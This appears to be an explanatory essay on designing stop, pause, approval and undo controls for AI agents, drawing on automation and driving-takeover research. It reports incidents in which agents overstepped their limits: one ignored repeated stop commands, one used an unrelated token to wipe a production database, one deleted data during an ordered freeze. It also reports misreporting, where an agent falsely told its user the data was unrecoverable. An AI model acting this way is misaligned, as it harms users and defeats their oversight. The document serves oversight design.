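# Designing human controls for AI agents that work during an incident

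## What is a human control point?

A human control point is a place in an AI agent's work where a person can see, permit, change, stop or reverse what the agent does. Examples include the prompt that appears before an agent deletes a file, the button that halts a run, the list of steps already taken, and the trash folder from which someone can recover a deleted message. People now let agents run commands, manage files, send messages and spend money for long stretches without watching. When a run goes wrong, the person responsible has only the control points that someone built beforehand. Designers can draw on two older fields of study: how people supervise automated plants and aircraft, and how people use ordinary software.

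### From a request to an effect

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that act on files, accounts or other systems. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that agents differ from chatbots by working in a loop. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it has finished or needs a person's input. For example, an agent with access to the user's account can cancel a hotel booking instead of just explaining how to do it.

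The language model inside an agent produces only text. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it, and ordinary software carries out the request and passes the result back. Engineers increasingly call this software the harness, although *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that the word has no settled definition. Anthropic's policy post uses it narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under. The wider sense, which covers everything the model needs but does not supply itself, suits a discussion of controls better. In this sense, someone who presses a stop button is operating the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, describes the harness as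 determining what the model sees, what it can do, and how the system detects, constrains or repairs errors.

Suppose a woman with nine thousand unread messages types, "Clear out my inbox. Get rid of the newsletters and anything old I don't need." The harness sends this to the model with a list of tools, perhaps search, read, label, delete and send. The model returns a request to search for newsletters. The harness runs the search through her mail provider and gives the results to the model, which then returns a request to delete the first five hundred messages. The harness checks that request against her permissions and sends it to the provider's server, which deletes the messages. The loop continues until the model returns an answer instead of a tool request.

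The options for intervening change along this path. Until the harness acts on it, the deletion is only text and can be blocked without loss. Once the harness sends the request to the mail server, the deletion is an action in progress, which the server may complete even if the agent halts. After the deletion is complete, people can only try to reverse it.

In practice, according to Anthropic, one reply from the model can contain several tool requests, and some tools, such as web search and code execution, run on the company's own servers. Those operations have usually finished before the developer's application receives any record of them, so it ordinarily can't ask the user about each one first. Harnesses also differ. *SkVM* (2026) describes some that offer a rich set of file and web tools and others that offer only basic reading, writing and command execution. Some can also start further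 agents that work in parallel. Two people who give the same instruction to the same model may therefore have quite different ways to stop it.

### The control points in one task

The first control point in the mailbox task comes when the owner sets limits. In Anthropic's applications, a user can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval, or blocked. The mailbox owner might allow reading, require approval for deletion, and block sending. For runs that last hours, *Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025) proposes a "run contract", a card that lists the time window, the spending cap, the definition of "done", and the actions the system will not take. The mailbox owner's contract might rule out permanent deletion and handling any email from her bank.

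Next she can review a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode that shows the user its whole plan to edit and approve before it does anything. Anthropic introduced this mode because long tasks produce so many separate approval prompts that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. By reviewing the plan, she can easily discover that the agent has taken "old" to mean one year when she meant five. But a plan written before the search will not mention the tax receipts that turn up among the newsletters.

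Once the run has begun, she may get an approval prompt, a request to permit one action before the agent takes it, such as deleting those five hundred messages. She can also watch the run by reading the trace, the record of the agent's steps and stated reasons. Watching changes nothing by itself, but without it she has no grounds for using the other controls. If something looks odd, she can pause the run, which should keep its state so that it can resume. She can also redirect the agent ("leave anything from the school alone") while the rest of the work continues, or stop the run.

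Designers can easily treat a pause and a stop as the same control, but someone who only suspects a mistake wants a pause. If her only option is a stop that throws away an hour's work, she has a reason to wait and see. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 publicly documented incidents involving AI agents, which they define broadly enough to include chatbots and voice assistants. In 81 of them, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the system, and in some the only remedy was to switch off the whole feature. Press coverage and public complaints shape such a collection, so the figure does not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use, but it does show that some systems give users too few options between letting the system continue and switching it off.

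After the agent acts, the owner can sometimes undo what it did. She can restore her messages if the agent moved them to the trash and the provider has not yet emptied it. Other steps are hard to reverse, and in *Intent by Discovery* Nielsen gives the examples of sending an email, booking a ticket and modifying a shared document. He recommends a receipt at the end of each task that lists what the agent changed, which systems it touched, what it assumed and what the user can still undo. Finally, the owner can take over during or after the run and sort the rest by hand, but to do this she needs to know how far the agent got.

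Whoever sets up the agent largely decides which of these control points exist. Wang and colleagues' central finding is that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on the agent's configuration, and not only on the model. If a mailbox agent can permanently delete messages without asking, its owner faces a very different emergency than if the same agent can only label them.

### Actionable, intelligible, accessible

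A control point can exist and still be useless. In *Agentic AI*, a 2026 article for the consultancy Onepoint, Claudine Audet wrote that every control point must be "actionable, intelligible, and accessible in the heat of the moment". She did not define these three words, and nobody can test a design against them without definitions.

A control is actionable if using it changes what happens, soon enough to matter. It is intelligible if its user can tell what is happening and what each choice will do. It is accessible if the responsible person can reach and operate it where they are, with the device and abilities they have. A control can have any two of these properties without the third.

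A control can be intelligible and accessible without being actionable. For example, a mailbox owner might have a large stop button on her phone, labeled "Stop now. Messages already deleted will not come back." She understands the label and has the phone in her hand. But if the agent puts three thousand permanent deletions into a single request and the mail server finishes them in two seconds, she doesn't have time to stop them.

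In another version of the case, she gets an approval prompt that does hold the deletion until she answers. It arrives on the same phone, and its "Allow" and "Deny" buttons both work. The text above the buttons lists four hundred message identifiers and an internal code for the destination folder. She cannot tell whose messages these are or whether she could get them back. The prompt is actionable and accessible but not intelligible, so her answer will be a guess.

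A stop control fails if the person responsible cannot reach it or use it. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a German man's Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was away. He could not stop it from his phone. Neighbours called the police, who entered the apartment and unplugged the device. The plug was a good stop control because it worked at once and needed no explanation, but the owner was not there to use it. A button on the right screen fails in the same way if the person responsible is blind and the button has no label that a screen reader can speak.

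Whether a control passes the three tests depends on who is using it and when. A systems administrator may understand a raw command that the mailbox owner does not, and a user may have ten seconds to spare when pressing the stop button during one task but none during the next. Audet's last phrase, about the heat of the moment, is therefore part of the requirement. A designer who tests the controls at a desk, knowing what is about to go wrong, does so under conditions that the eventual user will not have.

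### Older ideas about supervision and escape

Bainbridge (1983) described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which looked at chemical plants and flight decks where machines did the routine work and a human operator handled the abnormal. She observed that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave that person the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must monitor the system and take over in an emergency, and people are badly placed to do either. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, whereas an operator called in by an alarm must act on minimal information, with skills that have faded from disuse. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response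 for failures that develop within a few seconds. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Some hazards therefore develop too fast for a human control to be actionable in the sense used above, however well it is designed.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives a general description of supervisory control, in which a person interprets what is happening with a computer's help and sets subgoals that a computer then works automatically to meet. The supervisor plans, gives commands, monitors their execution, discovers when the machine fails or finishes, intervenes, and learns from experience. Sheridan also distinguishes the computer that deals with the person from the computers that deal with the task, and notes that communication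 between them is typically delayed and limited in bandwidth. Users of agents face a similar gap, because the window where someone types "stop" and the process that is deleting messages may be different programs on different machines.

The idea of an emergency exit comes from ordinary software. *Improving a human-computer dialogue* (Molich and Nielsen, 1990) lists nine principles for interfaces, including "Provide Clearly Marked Exits". People often choose a function by mistake, and they need a visible way out that does not require a long exchange with the machine. Molich and Nielsen also asked 77 designers, programmers and others to criticise a deliberately flawed telephone-directory program. On average, participants found 3.5 of its 8 serious problems, which is a reason to doubt that a design team will spot a bad exit by inspection alone. Cohoon (2026), a user-experience researcher at Lawrence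 Berkeley National Laboratory, applies the principle to AI systems. Her examples are the stop button, the option to branch a conversation from an earlier point, and version control for code.

The closest precursors of the three criteria date from the early 2000s. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) asked that any automated agent be observable, so that users can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directable, so that they can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to intervene. Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) developed both ideas in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, recalling that flight-management computers often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Observable corresponds roughly to intelligible, and directable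 to actionable. Neither idea has much to do with access, probably because a pilot or a plant operator is already sitting at the controls.

### What changes with agents

That assumption is one of several that no longer hold. Wang and colleagues write that research on supervisory control dealt with trained operators of fixed-function automation, while agents serve ordinary users who delegate open-ended tasks in natural language.

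An open-ended task has no fixed standard for judging an agent's work. Bainbridge could suggest that a display show the target value beside the actual one because a reactor has a correct temperature, but there is no target value for a tidy inbox. Whether deleting an invoice from 2019 is an error depends on what the owner wanted, and she may not have thought about it until she saw it happen. A status display for an agent therefore has to show how the agent has interpreted the goal as well as how far it has got, a point Nielsen makes when he revises his older guidelines to cover AI.

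The lack of training matters just as much. Bainbridge's remedies, simulator practice and a period of hands-on control in each shift, require an employer and a training budget, and the mailbox owner has neither. She may see the stop control for the first time when she needs it, so it has to be clear to someone with no training.

According to Nielsen, a usable instruction states the outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and the boundary of what the system may do on its own. People tend to state only the outcome. Even when they spell out a constraint in ordinary language, such as "don't delete anything until I say so", it is more text for the model to process, and its effect depends on how the model responds. The same is true of typing "stop" into a chat. In one case listed by Wang and colleagues, an agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated stop commands. Klein and colleagues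 described an alternative in 2004: policies that limit what an agent can do without requiring its cooperation. For example, if the owner blocks the delete tool in the harness, the harness can refuse a deletion request however the model has interpreted her instructions.

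## What has gone wrong when people tried to stop an agent?

The owner of the Gmail inbox posted screenshots of her attempts to halt the agent, so her case is unusually well documented. Most of the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues collected are documented only in press coverage. Readers can learn which kinds of control fail from a large collection of such reports, and how they fail from the few first-hand accounts.

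### What the incident record contains

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used two public databases of reported cases in which an AI system caused harm or controversy. As of June 2026, the AIAAIC Repository held 2,249 records and the AI Incident Database held 1,505. The researchers searched for 98 named agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked these against the linked news reports and excluded 135 that did not involve an agent by their definition, 52 in which no failure or harm had occurred, and 68 in which the harm did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

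The researchers also sampled 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that rate holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents. All 23 fit the existing categories.

Two of the researchers developed those categories from the incidents themselves. They described what had broken down in 200 randomly chosen cases, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the category, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They also coded each incident's autonomy as low if the user was involved in each contribution the agent made (453 incidents), or high if the agent led while the user delegated, approved or observed (242 incidents).

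The result is a list of 12 failure modes, and one incident can fall under several. Five concern the controls themselves, describing what a person could see, stop or undo. The other seven are: agents that exceed what the user asked for (261 incidents), information of unclear origin (224), errors that nobody notices in time (152), confusion about what the agent is or whom it represents (88), behaviour that drifts over repeated use (56), unhealthy dependence on the agent (54), and permissions that last longer than they are needed (44).

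| Failure mode | What it means | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited visibility | Users cannot tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | Users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but there is no real chance to stop the action before it takes effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
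| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop, override or take over, and does not regain control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Those affected cannot undo the action, correct the outcome or get a remedy | 42 | 22 | 20 |

A user asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, to clean up a desktop, but could not see which files it was removing until a folder with some 15 years of family photographs was gone. At an Australian telecommunications company, an incident-management bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

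High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the collection but 90% of the cases with no timely intervention. This is plausible because a person who handles each output can usually object before anything happens, while an agent that carries out several steps alone may hand back control only after the damage is done.

These counts don't measure how common a failure is. The databases probably over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and they mostly miss failures that companies catch internally or that nobody notices. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, with the high-autonomy ones mostly in the later years, so comparing the two autonomy levels partly means comparing old products with new ones.

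People may also struggle to notice that an agent is failing. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) classified failures in 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and then questioned 73 experienced users. The users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice. One of the failures they had encountered most often was an agent using up time and computing power without making progress, which news reports are unlikely to cover.

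### OpenClaw: a stop command the user did not know

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions through a chat app on her phone. After trying it for weeks on a small test inbox, she pointed it at her real inbox in February 2026 and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier parts of a long conversation so that the model can continue. The condensed version omitted her instruction.

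Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's post and describes timestamped screenshots. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with a note about trashing everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

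Yue could see the deletions as they happened, and the chat she was holding had a working stop control that she didn't know about. Before OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, the software halted a run only if a message consisted entirely of "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". None of Yue's messages matched, so the software treated them as ordinary conversation. Someone on X pointed out to her that "stop" alone would have worked. It is not very strange that she hadn't tried it, though PC Gamer (2026) thought it was, because people who get no response tend to add words for emphasis, and any added word prevented a match.

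The developers added more stop commands within days. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw", "do not do that" and other new phrases, including stop words in several languages, and say that commands now work with exclamation marks. All three of Yue's phrases now appear on the current help page, OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. But a message must still match a listed phrase to stop the agent. By default, anything else typed during a run steers the agent without stopping it.

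How much Yue lost is less certain than retellings suggest. Wang and colleagues write that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database (2026) records only that it "attempted to delete" them. The command in Yue's screenshots moves messages to the trash, where the owner can usually restore them for a while.

### PocketOS: nine seconds, and a false picture of the backups

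*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* is a first-hand account by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. In April 2026 the company's coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's then flagship model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the cloud company Railway. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. A single request deleted the production database in nine seconds, with no confirmation step. The newest backup that Crane could find was three months old.

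A stop button would not have helped, because nobody could have noticed the deletion and reacted in that time. The outcome depended on whether Crane could undo the deletion, and for more than thirty hours Railway could not tell him. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

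Railway recovered the data, as both the company and Tom's Hardware reported. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer configures any. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, so part of the emergency was a display failure that left the person who needed the data unable to tell that it still existed.

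The reply also concedes that a volume deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made in Railway's dashboard, but was immediate and irreversible if made through the API, the interface that other programs use. Automated scripts had long relied on the API to carry out any request they sent. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay there too. The delay protects the customer without a confirmation prompt, which an unattended script could not answer.

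Some gaps may remain. In an undated exchange on Railway's support forum (Subham, *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*), a customer was told that project deletions from the command line or the API were still immediate and permanent. Another customer there asked for the same rescue as PocketOS after a deletion inside a database (*accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*), and was told that this was a very different scenario from deleting a whole volume.

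Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Railway's Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

### Replit: a freeze in words only

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building a prototype with Replit, a browser-based service whose agent writes and runs programs. By the eighth day he was complaining that the agent made changes he hadn't requested and invented data. He had declared a freeze and told the agent, in capitals, to make no more changes without his explicit permission. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

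It was already too late to stop the agent when Lemkin asked it whether he could get the data back. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) recounts that the agent wrongly told him he could not. A user who believed this might have abandoned recoverable data. The model was producing a plausible reply, but a person in Lemkin's position needs information from the system that holds the backups.

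The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution, and so does the written confession that Crane got from his agent. A model composes such an account when someone asks for one, and the account is not a log of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically. He also promised better backups and a mode in which the agent could only plan and chat. These changes suggest that Lemkin had lacked a way to enforce his freeze. He had only told the agent about it in the conversation, and the agent kept its access to the live database throughout.

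### Kiro: an approval rule that did not apply

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, work on a problem. Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in. A service in mainland China was out for about thirteen hours. The customers who lost the service had never dealt with the agent and had no control over it.

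AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change. According to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions, and the engineers in this case did not need a second approval. A senior employee said the engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention" and called this outage and an earlier one small but foreseeable, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

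Amazon published a rebuttal that attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only one service, a tool for viewing cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* reported that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing service, so Amazon and the newspaper may partly be disagreeing about what counts as an AWS outage.

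Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have done the same damage, but its explanation and the employees' complaint both point to the lack of a second reviewer. A two-person rule works because someone with separate judgement checks the change. The agent acted with the engineer's permissions and no rule required a second approval, so nobody else checked. Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for production access.

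How a company labels such an event also affects what enters incident databases. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document about a later set of outages first cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

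### Instructions and enforced limits

Yue, Lemkin and Crane had all put prohibitions in writing. Crane's were in the rules that his company's coding agent received with every task. A written prohibition works only if it remains in the text that the model receives and the model follows it. An enforced limit, such as blocking a delete tool in the harness, would hold even if the model had never seen the rule.

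Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent treats a prohibition in its prompt as a request to weigh against others, not as a boundary. Crane agreed, writing that system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, are "advisory, not enforcing". The cases support this view and show that instructions can fail in more than one way. Yue's instruction was lost from the conversation, but the agents at Replit and PocketOS could quote their rules afterwards, so better memory alone would probably not have saved either database.

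The conclusion needs a qualification, because typed words can be an enforced control if the harness, rather than the model, acts on them. When an OpenClaw user sends "stop", the harness recognises the word and ends the run without involving the model. Yue had to type commands and conversation into the same box, and nothing showed her which words would be treated as commands.

The software that enforces limits on an agent can also fail. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite an explicit order to halt. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which should keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves.

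Instructions remain useful for distinctions that no permission setting can express, such as which newsletters somebody still reads. But they work often enough that people can trust them too much. Yue's instructions worked for weeks on the test inbox, and she said afterwards that this had made her overconfident. Those weeks were evidence that the model usually complied, but not of what would happen when it didn't.

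### Controls between delegation and shutdown

Wang and colleagues argue that users need controls between delegating a task and shutting the agent down. As an example, they cite a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for about $31. If it had been configured only to report, it would have returned a list instead.

Lemkin's case fits this argument because he wanted an agent that could advise but not write, and Replit did not yet offer one. In the other three cases, an intermediate control or a stop control existed but did not cover what happened. Railway had a 48-hour undo for volumes, but only in the dashboard. Railway says it also had narrower tokens, but the easiest setup path led to the broadest one. AWS had two-person approval, but not for the engineers using Kiro. OpenClaw recognized some stop words, but not the ones Yue typed. It is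 more useful to list every way an agent can take a destructive action and check which controls apply to each than to ask only whether each control exists, which would not have revealed the gaps in these three cases.

Some of these controls cannot be part of the agent's interface. PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully, but only Railway could delay a deletion or keep a backup out of the agent's reach. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that an operation can be undone only if it preserves whatever the reversal needs.

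More approval prompts would not prevent every failure either. The researchers note that the one operation that matters may have no checkpoint, or that people may come to approve requests without reviewing them. Huang adds that a long series of individually acceptable steps can lead to something that nobody authorised.

Incident reports cannot show how much intermediate controls help, because they record cases where controls failed or were missing. A deletion that a permission check blocked rarely makes the news. Wang and colleagues propose measuring the benefit by changing only the configuration, with the same model and task, and recording whether the user could have seen, stopped and undone each failure.

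## What does pressure do to the person at the controls?

To stop an agent in time, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and operate the control. The control then needs some time to take effect, because the command has to reach whatever is doing the damage. The time budget compares the sum of these times with the time left before the harm becomes irreversible:

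notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time left

Both sides start when the agent begins the harmful step. If the left side is larger, the control fails, however well designed it is. Pressure matters because it lengthens several terms on the left.

### Three worked budgets

The human times in this table are assumptions made for the arithmetic. The first column is for an engineer who happens to be watching the screen, and the other two are for a mailbox owner and an office manager who each have a phone nearby.

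| Step | Nine-second deletion | Slow mass deletion of email | Payment held for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 s | 60 s | 120 s |
| Understand | 5 s | 20 s | 60 s |
| Decide | 2 s | 10 s | 60 s |
| Act | 2 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Take effect | 1 s | 20 s | 5 s |
| Total | 14 s | 125 s | 265 s |
| Time left | 9 s | up to 1 hour | 600 s |

The PocketOS database disappeared in nine seconds, and an attentive engineer would have needed about fourteen to stop the deletion. A faster button would not have been enough, because noticing the problem, understanding it and deciding what to do would alone have taken eleven seconds. An approval prompt works because the deletion doesn't start until someone has answered. A delay also works, because with a 48-hour hold like Railway's, someone who discovers the mistake the next morning can still reverse it.

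In the email case, suppose the agent permanently deletes 9,000 messages over an hour, in batches of 50 every twenty seconds. The harm accumulates, so it is useful to ask how many messages the owner loses before her stop takes effect. At 2.5 messages a second, she loses about 310 in 125 seconds. If she could find and press the stop button in one second instead of fifteen, she would save 35 of them. If the alert reached her in ten seconds instead of sixty, she would save 125. Designers should usually shorten the longest delay first, which is seldom the time it takes to find and press the button.

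The payment has 335 seconds to spare, but that depends on how soon the manager notices the alert. The last four steps take 145 seconds of the ten minutes, so she has to notice it within 455 seconds, or about seven and a half minutes. If she is in a meeting and checks her phone every quarter of an hour, she will often be too late, even with the same phone and button. What the bank does if she hasn't responded after ten minutes then matters a great deal, because releasing the payment loses the money, while cancelling it means a supplier gets paid late.

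### How long people take to return to a task

The largest body of measurements on this comes from cars that drive themselves part of the time. The driver may read or watch a film until the car signals the driver to take over. Takeover time is measured from that signal, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first steering or braking.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. They averaged 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Because each of these times is already a group average, individual drivers must have varied more.

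Some of the variation in takeover times has known causes. In experiments that changed one condition at a time, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take over. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over. In a handful of studies, those who got only a visual request were about 1.4 seconds slower than those who got a sound. Drivers also took longer when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since a driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and sits up first.

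The mean takeover time is the wrong number to design for, because takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, and crashes come from that tail. The published means also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues say their meta-analysis cannot settle what time budget is safe. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) nonetheless gives their mean, 2.72 seconds, as what is generally considered the minimum time a driver needs, even though many drivers take longer. The paper's own road-vehicle tests are more useful. When two cars drifted out of their lanes, they asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand. Both times are shorter than the fastest group average in the meta-analysis. A driver who relied on the request would not have had time to respond, just as nobody had time to stop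 the nine-second deletion.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines the time a car should allow the driver as the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. (Driving researchers use "time budget" only for this allowance, the right side of the inequality above.) Many experiments allow seven seconds for a distracted driver, but some of the reviewed evidence suggests that this is too short. Across the studies that recommended a figure, the takeover itself averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00, so drivers needed more than twice as long to do the job well as to begin it. If the request comes very early, however, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

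People can also react before they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) summarises experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, reacted most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with sixteen to thirty. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeover times to harsher acceleration, more weaving and moderately more crashes. Urgent situations may produce both the quick reactions and the crashes, so the correlation doesn't prove that haste causes the crashes. It is still a good reason not to judge a stop control only by how fast people press it.

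If people need tens of seconds to rebuild their picture of a task, they need something safe to do first. For an agent, the obvious candidate is a pause, which halts it while the owner works out what has happened. In the email example, pausing first keeps the agent from acting during the thirty seconds the owner spends understanding and deciding, which saves 75 messages.

Some designs also account for a person who doesn't respond. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a simulator in which drivers could sleep while the car drove. To wake them, the car raised the seat, displayed a steering wheel with the words "Please take over!" and announced that the automation would switch off in thirty seconds. A tone sounded every five seconds and then continuously, and at the end the car came to a standstill. An agent that wakes an engineer at night could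 likewise give one instruction, show the time remaining, and ensure a safe outcome if nobody answers.

### Surprise, stress and divided attention

Aviation researchers distinguish startle from surprise. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise occurs when what a person perceives doesn't match what they expected, including when an expected event fails to happen. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) reports that startle disrupts simple movements for about three seconds and complex ones for up to ten, and impairs thinking for thirty to sixty seconds. Surprise confuses people and makes the right procedure harder to remember, and it lasts longer when they have to revise what they believed. Attention goes to whatever is most conspicuous, which may not be what matters most.

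Somebody whose agent is quietly deleting files will more often be surprised than startled, unless the alert itself startles them. The driving studies found that sound helps people notice, but a sudden, loud alert could delay their response and lose some of the seconds gained by noticing sooner.

A recent experiment suggests that the longer estimates of impairment are not typical. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 professional pilots fly eight scenarios in a moving simulator. As they flew, the pilots heard a number every two and a half seconds and clicked once if it was odd and twice if it was even. Each extra point on a five-point startle scale was associated with answers 49 milliseconds slower, so even the most startled pilots took only about a fifth of a second longer to answer.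 Surprise had no separate effect. Performance recovered quickly after a simulated lightning strike or a blank display.

The pilots did worse when they had to fly the aircraft by hand. After an engine failure, they answered about a quarter of a second later than during a normal take-off, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower. In the three scenarios that required the pilot to intervene, the effect lasted for the whole 28 seconds of measurement. The pilots knew they were in no danger, so real fright could well do more harm. But the result suggests that divided attention is a large part of the problem, and designers can reduce it. While a person is dealing with a fault, the interface should not also require them to read a stream of new output or answer unrelated approval prompts.

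*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), found that stress also impairs working memory, which holds and updates information over short periods, and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch from one rule to another. Stress had a mixed effect on self-restraint. People under stress got better at holding back an action but worse at ignoring distractions. Dang (2017) disputes that distinction, arguing that the meta-analysis put some of the tests in the wrong category.

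There are exceptions to the finding on working memory as well. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) put 21 young pilots through a stern filmed interview and mental arithmetic, and gave 21 others a relaxed version. The two groups did about equally well overall on a memory test, and the stressed pilots were slightly more accurate at moderate difficulty (95% against 92%). However, they took the test after the stressful part was over, which is easier than having to remember something during an incident.

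People can still act under stress, but a control should not depend on their memory. The interface should show the available actions so that the person only has to recognise the right one. OpenClaw's stop words did not meet this requirement, because Yue had to recall one of them. The controls should also show which agent is running, what it was asked to do and what it has changed so far, so that the person doesn't have to remember these facts from another screen.

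Time pressure changes how people read and choose. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they chose between options described as either gains or losses. People in a hurry looked at less of the information and were swayed more by the wording, choosing safer options when they read about gains and riskier ones when they read about losses. A prompt that offers to "save 4,000 messages" may therefore get a different answer from one that warns of losing 5,000, even if both describe the same mailbox. The prompt should give both numbers and put the decisive fact first, because the person may read nothing else.

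Researchers commonly assume that hurried people rely more on quick recognition than on analysis, according to *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022). If so, they will press what looks familiar, which is an argument for offering two or three choices instead of eight and for keeping the stop control in the same place on every screen. It also suggests that "Stop" should never appear where "Allow" was a moment ago. None of the experiments involved stopping an agent, so these rules are inferences from general findings about attention and choice, but they take little effort to follow.

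### The 737 MAX

Designers who know all this can still rely on an assumption about people that nobody has checked. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found one behind the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

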